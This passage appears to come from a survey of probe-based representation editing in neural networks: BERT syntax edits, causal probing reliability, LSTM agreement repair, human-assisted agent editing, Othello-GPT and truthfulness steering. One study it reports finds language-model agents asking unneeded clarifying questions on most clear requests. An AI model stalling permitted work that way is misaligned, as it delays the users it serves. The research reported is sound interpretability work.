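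The methods produce different edits once the probe has hidden layers. In the earlier case, "car near" means that two entries of z have opposite signs, and a probe can score this as |z₁ − z₂| − |z₁ + z₂|, which is positive when the signs differ. From z = (1, 2), the quickest way to raise the score is to lower the first entry until it turns negative. From z = (2, 1), it is to lower the second. No fixed direction is quickest from both points, but gradient descent finds the right direction from each.

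Tucker and colleagues ran their experiments with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam is an optimiser that scales each entry's step by the recent size of that entry's gradient. They stopped once 5,000 updates in a row had brought no improvement. With the logistic probe above, Adam would keep only the signs of the entries of w, so both entries of z' would move by equal amounts. The rule that every step lies along w is therefore exact only for plain gradient descent.

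### Two parses of one sentence

Tucker and colleagues changed the representation of grammatical structure, which linguists draw as a tree linking the words of a sentence. A distance probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and a depth probe predicts how far each word sits below the top of the tree. They trained linear probes of both kinds, as well as distance probes with two and three layers. To edit a sentence's representation, they chose a tree and adjusted z' until the probe's predictions fitted it.

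Their test sentences were ambiguous, so each had two legitimate trees. They edited the model's representations toward each tree in turn and checked whether its output followed. They tested two BERT models, one trained to fill in missing words and one trained further to answer questions by picking out a stretch of text.

| Model | Sentence | What the tree decides | Effect of edits with distance probes |
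|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" | "Were" if she saw both, "was" if the dog begins a new clause | As grammar predicts |
| Missing word | "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran" | An adverb if the vet ran, a word like "she" if the dog scratched the vet | As grammar predicts |
| Question answering | "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" | Whether the women were desperate too | Not consistent |
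| Question answering | "The man saw the boy with the telescope" | Who had the telescope | Not consistent |

All the probes read grammatical structure well in both models, but in the missing-word model only the distance probes were useful for editing representations. With the three-layer distance probe, edits toward the "were" tree raised the probability of plural verbs more than edits toward the "was" tree did in layers 4 to 21 (of 25, counting the embeddings). Edits with the depth probe produced no consistent change. The multi-layer distance probes had clearer effects than the linear one, which goes against the usual advice to keep probes simple, although that advice is about reading representations. When an edit changes the model's output in the predicted direction, it gives some evidence that the probe found something the model uses.

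In the question-answering model, the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of tree did. The trees that the probes decoded from z' had the intended shape, so the edits had worked by that measure. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use grammatical structure, but acknowledged that the experiment couldn't prove it.

A year later, in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) gave another explanation, which is that z may contain the same information twice. If the probe relies on one copy and the model's later layers rely on the other, the edit changes the copy that those layers don't use. The researchers estimated how much the fourth layer of a BERT reveals about each word's depth in the tree. The whole vector carried 2.7 nats (a unit of information), its first half alone 2.2 and its second half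 alone 2.6, which means that a lot of the information was duplicated.

Their remedy was dropout, which blanks a random share of the entries of z during each round of probe training so the probe can't depend on one copy. With 40 percent of entries blanked, the depth probe could move the missing-word model too. Dropout probes also moved a question-answering BERT in the direction grammar predicts, most strongly in sentences that join two nouns or clauses with "and". This BERT was smaller than the one from 2021, so the result doesn't strictly overturn the earlier one. But without dropout, depth probes gave noisy results on the smaller model and distance probes gave weak ones, so the old method would have missed much of the effect. Although dropout made the probes more useful for editing structure, it made them slightly less accurate at reading it.

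Even with dropout, two BERTs trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another never shifted by more than 1 percent, whatever the probe. The models may not use grammatical structure for that task, or the probes may still have missed the part they use.

### The resemblance to adversarial attacks

The gradient method resembles an adversarial attack, which follows the gradient of a classifier's loss to alter an image until the classifier mislabels it, often with changes too small for a person to notice. The gradient method uses the same procedure, but it alters z instead of an image and uses the probe as the classifier.

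Tucker and colleagues see a difference in purpose between their edits and an attack on an image classifier. The attack pushes toward a wrong answer, while their edits push toward one of two correct readings of a sentence. An attack also succeeds as soon as it changes its target's output, whereas they want a z' that changes the outputs of both the probe and the model. This second difference matters more because the search doesn't use the model's output. If an edit toward the plural tree makes "were" more likely, that is not because the search was optimising for "were". A z' that changes only the probe's output is much closer to an ordinary adversarial example against the probe. The question-answering results from 2021 fit that description, whether the cause was duplicate information or something else.

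Later versions of the method openly borrow from adversarial attacks. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) caps the size of the edit at a value called ε. Raising the cap does more damage to other information, but a low cap may leave the property partly unchanged. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists Tucker and colleagues' technique among those that can use any differentiable probe, and warns that more powerful edits may do more collateral damage. A change in the model's behaviour could then come from that damage instead of the change to the property.

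Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this trade-off in BERT. They edited BERT's representations to change the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, such as "boy" in "the boy with the keys", and tested the result with a second set of probes trained on separate data. Completeness is how fully these probes' output changes to the new number for "boy". Selectivity is how little their output changes for "keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Three of the editing methods were standard adversarial attack algorithms run against a multi-layer probe. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

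| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

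AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, and the gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.62 percent of the time, but most settings of AlterRep in the last layer eliminated nearly all of that accuracy. INLP did far worse than AlterRep, although both used the same probes. Canby and colleagues argue that this is because "boys" is a natural counterpart to "boy", but English has no noun without number, so an erased z is unlike anything in the data used to train the second set of probes. This comparison may be unfair to erasure as a way of removing information, but it is a good reason to prefer counterfactual edits when studying how a model uses a property.

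These results also help interpret the relative clause experiment. AlterRep may have had no effect in BERT's first layers because a linear edit doesn't fully change the property there. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about negative results because the layers after an edit are nonlinear. If AlterRep works as well for clause boundaries as it does for number, an incomplete edit is a less likely explanation for the lack of effect in the last layers. By then BERT has probably already determined which noun the verb agrees with.

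### Turning an edited representation back into text

Nobody can tell from a list of 768 changed numbers what else changed along with the target property. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) convert the edited z' back into text, which they call a string counterfactual. They encode a short biography as a single vector, change the vector's gender information and pass the edited vector to an inverter made of two language models. The first drafts a text from the vector. The second repeatedly compares the draft's vector with the edited one and revises the draft until the two vectors are close.

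The edit used LEACE and a method called MiMiC, which transforms the vectors of men's biographies so that their mean and covariance match those of women's biographies, or the reverse. A stronger version, MiMiC+, then moves the vectors further along the difference between the two means. Human readers judged 86 percent of the male-to-female texts to be about a woman, compared with 10 percent of the originals. In the other direction, the share judged to be about a man rose from 3 to 82 percent, though the texts became less readable.

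The edits changed much more than names and pronouns. When the researchers changed men's biographies to women's, "Dr." often became "Ms", and words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more common. When they changed women's biographies to men's, "developer" became more common. After the stronger edit, a Florida lawyer's biography became one about family law and child custody. The encoder's representation of gender evidently included stereotypes about work, so an edit meant to change only gender changed those too.

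LEACE should make gender undetectable to a linear classifier, but after it was applied, readers judged 66 percent of the texts made from women's biographies to be about a man, up from 11 percent. They found the gender unclear in only 8 percent. The inverter still has to produce a text, and English biographies nearly always mention gender.

The inverter sometimes changes numbers and places, or paraphrases, even when nobody has edited the vector, so not every change in a text comes from the edit. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared word frequencies with those in texts that had gone through the inverter unedited. This removes consistent errors from the comparison but can't explain every difference in a single biography. Adding the MiMiC+ versions to the training data of a classifier that predicts professions also reduced the gap between men and women from 14.27 to 10.59 points, while accuracy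 fell only slightly, from 86.42 to 85.76 percent.

An edited z' may not exactly match the representation of any text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that for a standard kind of language model, under realistic assumptions about its training, the probability that any prompt produces a given steered representation is zero. Intuitively, a limited context window allows only finitely many prompts, so their representations are only finitely many points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of those points will almost never produce another.

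Mishra and colleagues also tested this on three small chat models, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its representations one word-piece at a time. It recovered the original prompts exactly from unedited representations, but failed at the first word-piece every time on steered ones. When they forced it to choose the nearest match, it usually returned the original prompt. The theorem alone is a strict test, since it would count a z' as unreachable even if it missed a natural representation by a millionth. The large distances in the experiments are more worrying for anyone who wants z' to be what z *would have been*.

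Inverting z' also doesn't show what text an edited model would produce. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's text with the text its edited version would have produced from the same random draws. A language model gives each possible next word a score and then picks one at random. An equivalent procedure adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the word with the highest total. Suppose "he" scores 2.0 and "she" 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.1. The totals are 2.3 and 1.6, so the model picks "he". If an edit changes the scores to 1.4 and 2.1, the same random numbers give 1.7 and 2.2, and the model picks "she". If an edit doesn't change the scores, the text stays the same, so any difference comes from the edit. For an existing sentence, the method first draws random numbers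 that would have led the original model to write it.

They applied this to several kinds of edit, using sentences that began with random openings from Wikipedia and had little to do with the edits' targets. Even the most precise method, which alters a model's weights to change a single fact, changed about 10 to 15 percent of the text. Steering for gender or honesty also altered unrelated sentences. This is partly because changing one word changes the context for every word after it. Results were also mixed on sentences about the edited fact. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, 54.6 percent of the new sentences placed it there and the rest still placed it in Paris. In one, the museum's founder also changed from a Frenchman to a pope.

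Researchers can also change a representation by editing a description of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a representation in words and another to rebuild the representation from the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its representation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt a representation from each version, and added the scaled difference to z. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. The descriptions can also include false details about the text the model has read, so a researcher may edit a detail that z never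 contained.

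## Using the same update to correct behaviour

If a model represents a property incorrectly, writing in the right value can correct the mistake and test whether the model uses that property. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did both at once in *Under the Hood*, three years before the counterfactual edits in BERT. They used probes to find where a language model stopped representing grammatical number correctly, then used the same kind of probe to restore the correct number.

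### Repairing grammatical number

The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before transformers. It processes a sentence one word at a time and carries forward two vectors, the hidden state and the memory cell, which must hold anything from earlier words that will matter later. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", they must retain the fact that "estimate" is singular until the model reaches the verb. This is harder when a noun of the opposite grammatical number, called an attractor, comes between the subject and the verb.

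Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to predict from these vectors whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In the upper layer's memory cell, the probes were right 91 percent of the time on sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and 65 percent of the time on sentences where it did the reverse. To find when the information went wrong, they trained a separate probe for each position from the subject to the verb, using sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy was below chance for two words.

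The researchers therefore edited the vectors at the subject. They paused the LSTM there, ran a probe on the hidden state and memory cell of each of its two layers, and compared the predictions with the correct grammatical number. They moved each vector one gradient step toward the correct answer, with a step size of 0.5, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. Tucker and colleagues later repeated the same update until the probe's loss stopped falling.

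The LSTM gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 85.4 percent of sentences, up from 78.1 percent. On nonsense sentences, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type, the share rose from 70.7 to 75.6 percent. The test set is small, with 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so these gains amount to 3 more correct sentences out of 41 and 18 more out of 369.

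In the sentence about the official estimate, the unedited LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). The edit lowered "suggest" to −6.44 and left "suggests" almost unchanged at −5.69. It also barely changed the probabilities of the words in between. Probes became more accurate later in the sentence, even on parts of the LSTM that the edit had not directly changed, so the network was carrying the correction forward.

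Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found information the LSTM uses, since a probe that relied on an irrelevant quirk of the vectors should not have improved the choice of verb. *Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 review, gives the same interpretation. Giulianelli and colleagues also concluded that researchers could use probes to influence networks as well as to analyse them.

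The experiment would have been stronger evidence that the model uses this information if it had included, for comparison, a push toward the wrong grammatical number or a random push of the same size. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) later tested pushes toward the wrong number in BERT. BERT predicted the right verb form 91 percent of the time without edits, and the wrong form up to 85 percent of the time after edits that reversed the subject's number. The information was at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it was spread over several positions, so editing only one of them could miss part of it.

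Edits to grammatical number also work in larger models. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), adding a direction found in English sentences made a model choose plural verbs for singular subjects in Spanish, and subtracting it did the reverse. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied number in models of up to 32 billion parameters and steered it as the models generated text. Before each word, the method adds up the probabilities the model gives to "is", "are", "was" and "were". If the total is high enough, it reflects z across a plane perpendicular to the number direction, just strongly enough to switch the verb.

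### Supplying what an agent missed

The driving agent that fails to detect a nearby car comes from Tucker and colleagues' 2022 paper on agents. They wanted people to be able to help such an agent even though it had never trained with people and had no input for their advice. They call this the human-assisted decision-making problem.

In their formulation, several agents train to maximise a shared reward. Agent i has a policy πᵢ, which maps its observation oᵢ to an action. At test time a person joins with an observation of their own, o_h. The task is to find a hybrid policy h that chooses the agent's action from all three:

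aᵢ = h(o_h, oᵢ, πᵢ)

A good h achieves a high reward. Usually a person who supervises a machine watches its output and decides when to take over. Here the person contributes an observation and the agent's network still picks the action. The definition of a hybrid policy also includes a person who ignores the agent and takes control. Editing the agent's representation makes most sense when the person and the agent each have information the other lacks.

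Tucker and colleagues built their method mostly from tools for explaining networks. TCAV measured how the output changes when the representation z moves slightly in a concept's direction. Amnesic probing suggested that several classifiers could capture a property better than one. Tucker's group took the update from their own 2021 work on BERT, which made it possible to use probes with hidden layers. To help an agent, they train a probe for the property the person can observe, then adjust z until the probe outputs the value the person reports.

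The paper prints the update with a plus sign:

z' = z' + δ∇L(p(z'), s')

Here p is the probe, s' is the value the person supplies and δ is the step size. As written, the update raises the probe's loss and pushes z away from the supplied value, so an agent that had missed a car would represent the road as even emptier. The sign should be a minus. The experiments used a standard gradient-descent optimiser, which ran for a fixed number of steps or until the loss fell below 0.001. Tucker and colleagues also described the same update as gradient descent in 2021.

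### Two neurons with the same information

Their own addition was the dropout probe, which they also used in their BERT study that year to handle duplicate information. They illustrate the problem with an image classifier in which two of 32 neurons both encode whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. A probe can read this property perfectly from either neuron, even if the classifier's later layers ignore that neuron.

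Suppose both neurons equal −1 for an animal and 1 for a vehicle. A probe with weights (2, 0) gives animals a score of −2 and vehicles a score of 2. So does a probe with weights (1, 1). They read equally well, but gradient descent on z moves along the weight vector, so they write differently:

| Probe weights | Animal's z | z' after raising the score from −2 to 2 | Neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|
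| (2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | First only |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | Both |

The first edit leaves the two neurons with conflicting values, which never happens for a real image in this example. The second edit gives them exactly the values they have for a real vehicle.

Ordinary training does not favour (1, 1), but training with dropout does. If each neuron has a 50 percent chance of being blanked, the probe with weights (2, 0) loses all its information half of the time, while the one with weights (1, 1) loses it only when both neurons are blanked, a quarter of the time. Dropout therefore favours probes that spread their weight over every copy. The researchers switch dropout off when they edit z.

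To check that real agents store information redundantly, Tucker and colleagues compared the two halves of a representation, as they did with BERT. They took a 128-entry vector Z from an agent moving around a grid, with halves Z₁ and Z₂, and estimated the mutual information I between each of these and the obstacles in the eight surrounding cells, S. Their measure of redundancy is

R = I(S; Z₁) + I(S; Z₂) − I(S; Z)

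Each half carried about 0.7 nats and the whole vector 0.8, so the redundancy is R = 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 nats. If the halves had carried entirely separate information, the whole vector would have carried 1.4 nats. The paper says this proves that the encoding is redundant, which is too strong. The estimator trains a small network to maximize a lower bound on mutual information, so its estimates can be too low. If the estimate for the whole vector is too low, the calculation overstates the redundancy.

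More recent work makes redundancy more plausible in general. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he tested. In their Gemma experiments, Tiwari and colleagues removed two kinds of features. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily shifted the probe's reading by 0.24 in relative terms, while removing features that the model's answer was also sensitive to shifted it by 0.05. The shared features mattered more to the model's answers. The probe and the model therefore relied partly on different features, but those features may not have been copies of the same information.

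Dropout may also help for another reason. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared ordinary linear regression probes with ridge probes, which add a penalty on the squared weights. In the two-neuron example, this penalty also favours (1, 1) over (2, 0), since 1² + 1² = 2 and 2² + 0² = 4. Emneby and colleagues tested probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model. On the data used to fit the probes, the ordinary probe had an error of 0.067 and the ridge probe 0.251. Writing along the ordinary probe's direction was no better than leaving the model alone (an error of 13.7 either way), while writing along the ridge probe's direction cut that error to 7.1. They attribute the ordinary probe's failure to the large weights it gives to directions in which z hardly varies, which can happen without duplicate information. But they chose the strength of the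 penalty by checking which edits worked, so the model's output influenced the choice of ridge probe. They didn't test dropout.

### Images, traffic and a lost child

Tucker and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier and two kinds of simulated agent. Each time, they trained the main network, froze it, trained a probe on its representations, and edited those representations at test time. They repeated this with five networks trained from scratch and with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9.

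The image test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The classifier was a six-layer network from an online tutorial and got about 51 percent right. The researchers edited its third layer to encode whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. With linear probes, accuracy rose to about 53 percent without dropout and 54 percent with it, as long as the update ran for 600 steps. Two-layer probes did much better than linear ones, but three-layer probes brought a smaller gain than two-layer ones.

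In the traffic test, cars crossed an intersection on a grid. Each car chose to go or stop based on its own location and the contents of the eight cells around it. After training, they collided less than 1 percent of the time. When the researchers blanked out nearby cars in one car's input, only 86 percent of two-car runs avoided a collision. They then used 50 gradient steps at every moment of the run to add information about other traffic near the intersection to the impaired car's representation, which raised the median above 99 percent. Dropout rates up to 0.8 made no significant difference, but a rate of 0.9 lowered the result to 94 percent. These cars' representations were also redundant, so redundant encoding doesn't always cause an ordinary probe to fail.

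The last test had two agents on a five-by-five grid, a "parent" that could move and a "child" that couldn't. The child received its own location once, at the start. The parent received its own location and any obstacles in the surrounding cells. The child had to send its location to the parent, and the parent had to get there within 20 moves without hitting anything. The agents developed their own message code during training, and all five teams succeeded 100 percent of the time.

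The researchers impaired the child by giving it the wrong corner as its location, and the parent by hiding the obstacles. They then used probes for the child's location and the parent's nearby obstacles to write the correct values back.

| Test | Information written | Success without edits (%) | Best reported success with edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, linear probe | Animal or vehicle | About 51 | About 54 |
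| Traffic, one car impaired | Other cars near the intersection | 86 | Over 99 |
| Child has wrong location | Child's true location | 0 | Nearly 80 |
| Both agents impaired | Child's location and nearby obstacles | 0 | 72 |

When only the parent was impaired, about half of the runs failed without edits, and edits again raised the success rate. More gradient steps helped, and dropout rates between 0.5 and 0.8 often did better than no dropout. For the lost child, edits at only the first two moments gave nearly 80 percent success at a dropout rate of 0.9, the rate that had done worst in traffic. Small amounts of dropout seemed to make these short edits worse, which Tucker and colleagues could not explain. Users would therefore have to tune the dropout rate for each task.

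### Simpler ways to use the same information

The image test has no comparison with the most obvious use of the person's information, which is to rule out every class in the wrong category. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 40 percent chance of being a truck, 35 percent of being a cat and 25 percent of being a dog. If a person says it's an animal, delete "truck" and rescale the rest:

P(cat | animal) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25) ≈ 0.58

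The classifier now predicts "cat". This method doesn't need a probe, and it never turns a right answer into a wrong one, because the right class always belongs to the category the person names. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the method also combines them correctly with the new fact.

The gain could easily be larger than 3 points. If the classifier's first choice were in the wrong category for 10 percent of pictures, and its highest-ranked choice in the right category were correct for half of those, accuracy would rise by 5 points. An edit at the third layer could still do better, since the later layers might use the category to tell one animal from another. Without the comparison, though, we know that the edit influences the classifier in a useful direction, but not whether editing is a good way to improve it.

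The traffic result has a similar weakness. The researchers removed the other cars from one car's input, so the simplest repair would be to put them back. Editing z makes more sense when the input is a camera image, where adding a realistic car is hard, or when the input has no way to represent the person's information.

When the person knows what the output should be, the probe may also be unnecessary. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, adjust z using the gradient of the model's own output, raising the score of "are" and lowering that of "is". They measured reliability as Canby and colleagues did, by combining completeness and selectivity. On verb agreement in Llama-3-8B, their method scored 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep and 0.42 to 0.47 for two methods that follow a probe's gradient. The method can't show whether the model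 uses grammatical number, because it looks for any change that makes "are" more likely. It also requires someone to specify the word they want.

The lost child example is the best case for using a probe. A person may know where the child is but not which message it should send, since the agents invented the code. Once the person corrects the location represented in the child's network, the network produces a message and the parent responds to it. Similarly, a person can tell the parent about an obstacle without knowing where the parent is going, and the parent can choose a way around it.

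However, the experiment tested only one arrangement. In every impaired run, the parent started in the lower left, the child started in the upper right, and the false location was the upper left. The edit therefore replaced one particular corner with another, and the 80 percent might not hold for other locations. The baseline of zero is also unsurprising, because a parent that follows a message to the wrong corner will fail every time.

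A later study, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024), tested a similar method on harder images. It also adjusts z until a probe agrees with values supplied by a user, but adds a penalty for moving far from the original z. This improved predictions on CIFAR-10, with up to 143 attributes supplied instead of one, and on a set of animal photos, where nonlinear probes again did better than linear ones. On chest X-rays, the network had to predict whether an image was free of abnormal findings. Supplying the findings didn't help, even though they nearly always determine the answer.

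Laguna and colleagues got the X-ray edits to work by training the network's later layers to respond to them. They acknowledge that a specialist could override a prediction directly, but argue that the link between what a doctor observes and what the network predicts is often too complicated for the doctor to work out. That link is simple in the X-ray task, so the task isn't a good example of their argument.

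In all of Tucker and colleagues' experiments, the true label or the true state of the simulation stood in for the person's input, so that input was never wrong. The update does little to guard against wrong input. Stopping when the cross-entropy loss reaches 0.001 means the probe assigns the supplied value a probability of about 99.9 percent, whatever the agent itself observed. If the agent was right and the person wrong, the edit would replace good information with bad. A real hybrid policy would need some way to weigh the two sources, for example by setting a less extreme target when the person is unsure.

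### Larger models

The agents in these tests were tiny, with vectors of about 128 entries, and each had learned a single task. In their BERT study, Tucker and colleagues tried the same kind of correction on a larger network. They gave a question-answering model 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The singular verb "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. Writing the correct grammatical structure into the fourth layer improved the model's score, and the improvement was generally larger with higher dropout. The information supplied by the person making the correction again nearly revealed the answer, because the structure specifies which noun "which was green" describes.

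The same correction didn't significantly change the accuracy of the two BERTs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Other edits had not affected them either. One was already 99 percent accurate on the test sentences, so it could hardly improve. The other had much more room to improve, since it gave the same answer every time and was right half the time.

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied agents built on five open language models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters. With four of the models, the agent asked for clarification on more than 80 percent of clear requests. For example, it might ask which draft the user means when the user requests "the draft addressed to Sam" and there is only one such draft. The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a request was ambiguous and another to predict whether the agent would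 ask a question.

In those four models, the first probe usually classified the request as clear even when the agent then asked about it. Pushing z further toward "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 unnecessary questions in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in Gemma-2-2B, the two models in which the researchers tried it. Pushing z away from asking, along the second probe's direction, turned 72 to 100 percent of the questions into actions across the five models. That required pushing well beyond the average value for cases where the agent acted. Pushing only to the average worked on just 12 to 20 percent of questions in four of the models.

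Correct information evidently doesn't help an agent that already has it and doesn't act on it. The lost child's situation was different, because the child had the wrong location. Zavattari and colleagues came closer to that situation when they wrote the wrong belief into agents that had acted correctly. Making a clear request look ambiguous produced a question in 0 of 13 cases in Qwen and 1 of 12 in Gemma. These samples are small, so the true rates could be as high as 23 and 35 percent. The probes also had no dropout, so the edits may have changed a copy of the information that the decision doesn't depend on.

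Language-model agents also accept text, so a person with new information can usually type it. That removes much of the original reason for editing z, although typing doesn't always work. When Zavattari and colleagues added an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions, the simulated overseer had to step in more often in all three sets of runs (80 times instead of 67 in the first). But that instruction was about how to behave, and they did not test a message that supplied the missing fact.

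The fifth model, Phi-4, asked about only 36 percent of clear requests, and for those requests the probe's output was much closer to the value for ambiguous ones. Phi-4 may therefore ask unnecessary questions because it misreads the request, which supplying the right value might correct. That would have made it the best model for testing whether true information can correct a larger agent, but the researchers did not try that edit on it.

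## Explanation tools reused to steer language models

In the same year that Tucker and colleagues corrected their simulated agents, another group applied almost the same update to a transformer that had learned a board game. Over the next three years, researchers turned several more explanation tools into steering tools for language models. By 2025 there were enough of these tools for benchmarks to compare how well each one reads and edits a model's internal representations.

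### A board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained only to continue sequences also learns about the process that produces them. Their sequences were games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares with no description of the board or the rules.

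The model's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 percent after the researchers removed every game that opened on square C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the model.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model's representations contained the state of the board by training probes to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. The best linear probes were wrong on 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 percent for linear probes on a network with random weights. The error of probes with a hidden layer fell to 1.7 percent at the model's seventh layer but never went below 25 percent on the random network.

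They then used these probes to change one square at a time, taking the same kind of gradient steps as Tucker and colleagues, with the altered board as the probe's target. Editing one layer of a transformer is rarely enough, because later layers also use the representations at earlier positions in the game, which still encode the old board. The researchers therefore edited the last position at layer 4, ran the next layer, edited its output too, and continued through the final layer. In one example, the original disc reappeared in the layer after the first edit, and the new disc stayed only after they had repeated the edit at later layers.

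They tested 1,000 boards that could occur in a legal game and 1,000 that could not. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the impossible ones. An edit that changed only the probe's output, or that just damaged the model, would not make the model predict the legal moves for a board that no game can reach. This is some of the best evidence that a model uses what a probe has found.

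The researchers also used these edits to explain individual moves. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the predicted move's probability fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second model, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. Li and colleagues describe their maps of the squares that mattered as a generalisation of TCAV, which measures only the slope of the output at z.

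They also concluded that the board representation was essentially nonlinear. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear one by changing the probe's labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so "mine" usually switches colour from one move to the next. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A linear probe can't detect an either-or combination like this. With the new labels, simple vector arithmetic could control the model's moves without the gradient search.

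Later studies supported this account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises them as showing that the model first updates its internal representation of the board, then uses it to compute which moves are legal. The linear probes of 2022 performed poorly because of the labels researchers chose for them.

### Shifting attention heads toward the truth

Kenneth Li, who led the Othello work, next tried to make a language model more truthful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied Meta's open model LLaMA-7B using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They looked at the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other positions in the text.

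They attached true and false answers to each question, recorded the output of every head at the last word, and trained one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3 percent of the time. The researchers report a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's own answers, and suggest that the model holds information its answers don't reflect. Part of that gap comes from the difference between the tasks, since a probe chooses between two options and can be right half the time by guessing, while the model has to write an answer.

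The edit adds a fixed vector to the output of the K heads with the most accurate probes. If a is a head's output, then

a' = a + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is the strength. The researchers chose K = 48 and α = 15 for LLaMA-7B and applied the edit before every new word. They tried both the probe's weight vector and the difference of means for θ, and the latter worked better. The added vector is the same for every input, so a developer can store it in the model's constants and run the steered model with no extra computation. The edit is therefore also just as strong when the model was already about to give a true answer.

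The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other groups had trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Score without edit (%) | Score with edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 |

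Vicuna became more truthful partly by giving fewer informative answers. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 percent, more than its combined score did. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers suggests that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent.

A simpler method, including a few example questions and answers in the prompt, raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5 percent, higher than the edit did with the same amount of data. Using both gave 51.4 percent. The edit also improved accuracy on other tests without any new tuning. Accuracy rose from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on a set of real Google queries, and slightly, from 89.6 to 91.1 percent, on TriviaQA. These results fit the idea that the direction is related to truth in general and not just to TruthfulQA's questions, although all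 three tests only asked the model to rank given answers.

### Swapping part of a representation

The Othello-GPT experiments and inference-time intervention both start from a probe, but *distributed alignment search* (DAS) doesn't use one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses DAS to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, by looking for the directions that play the role of each variable in the algorithm.

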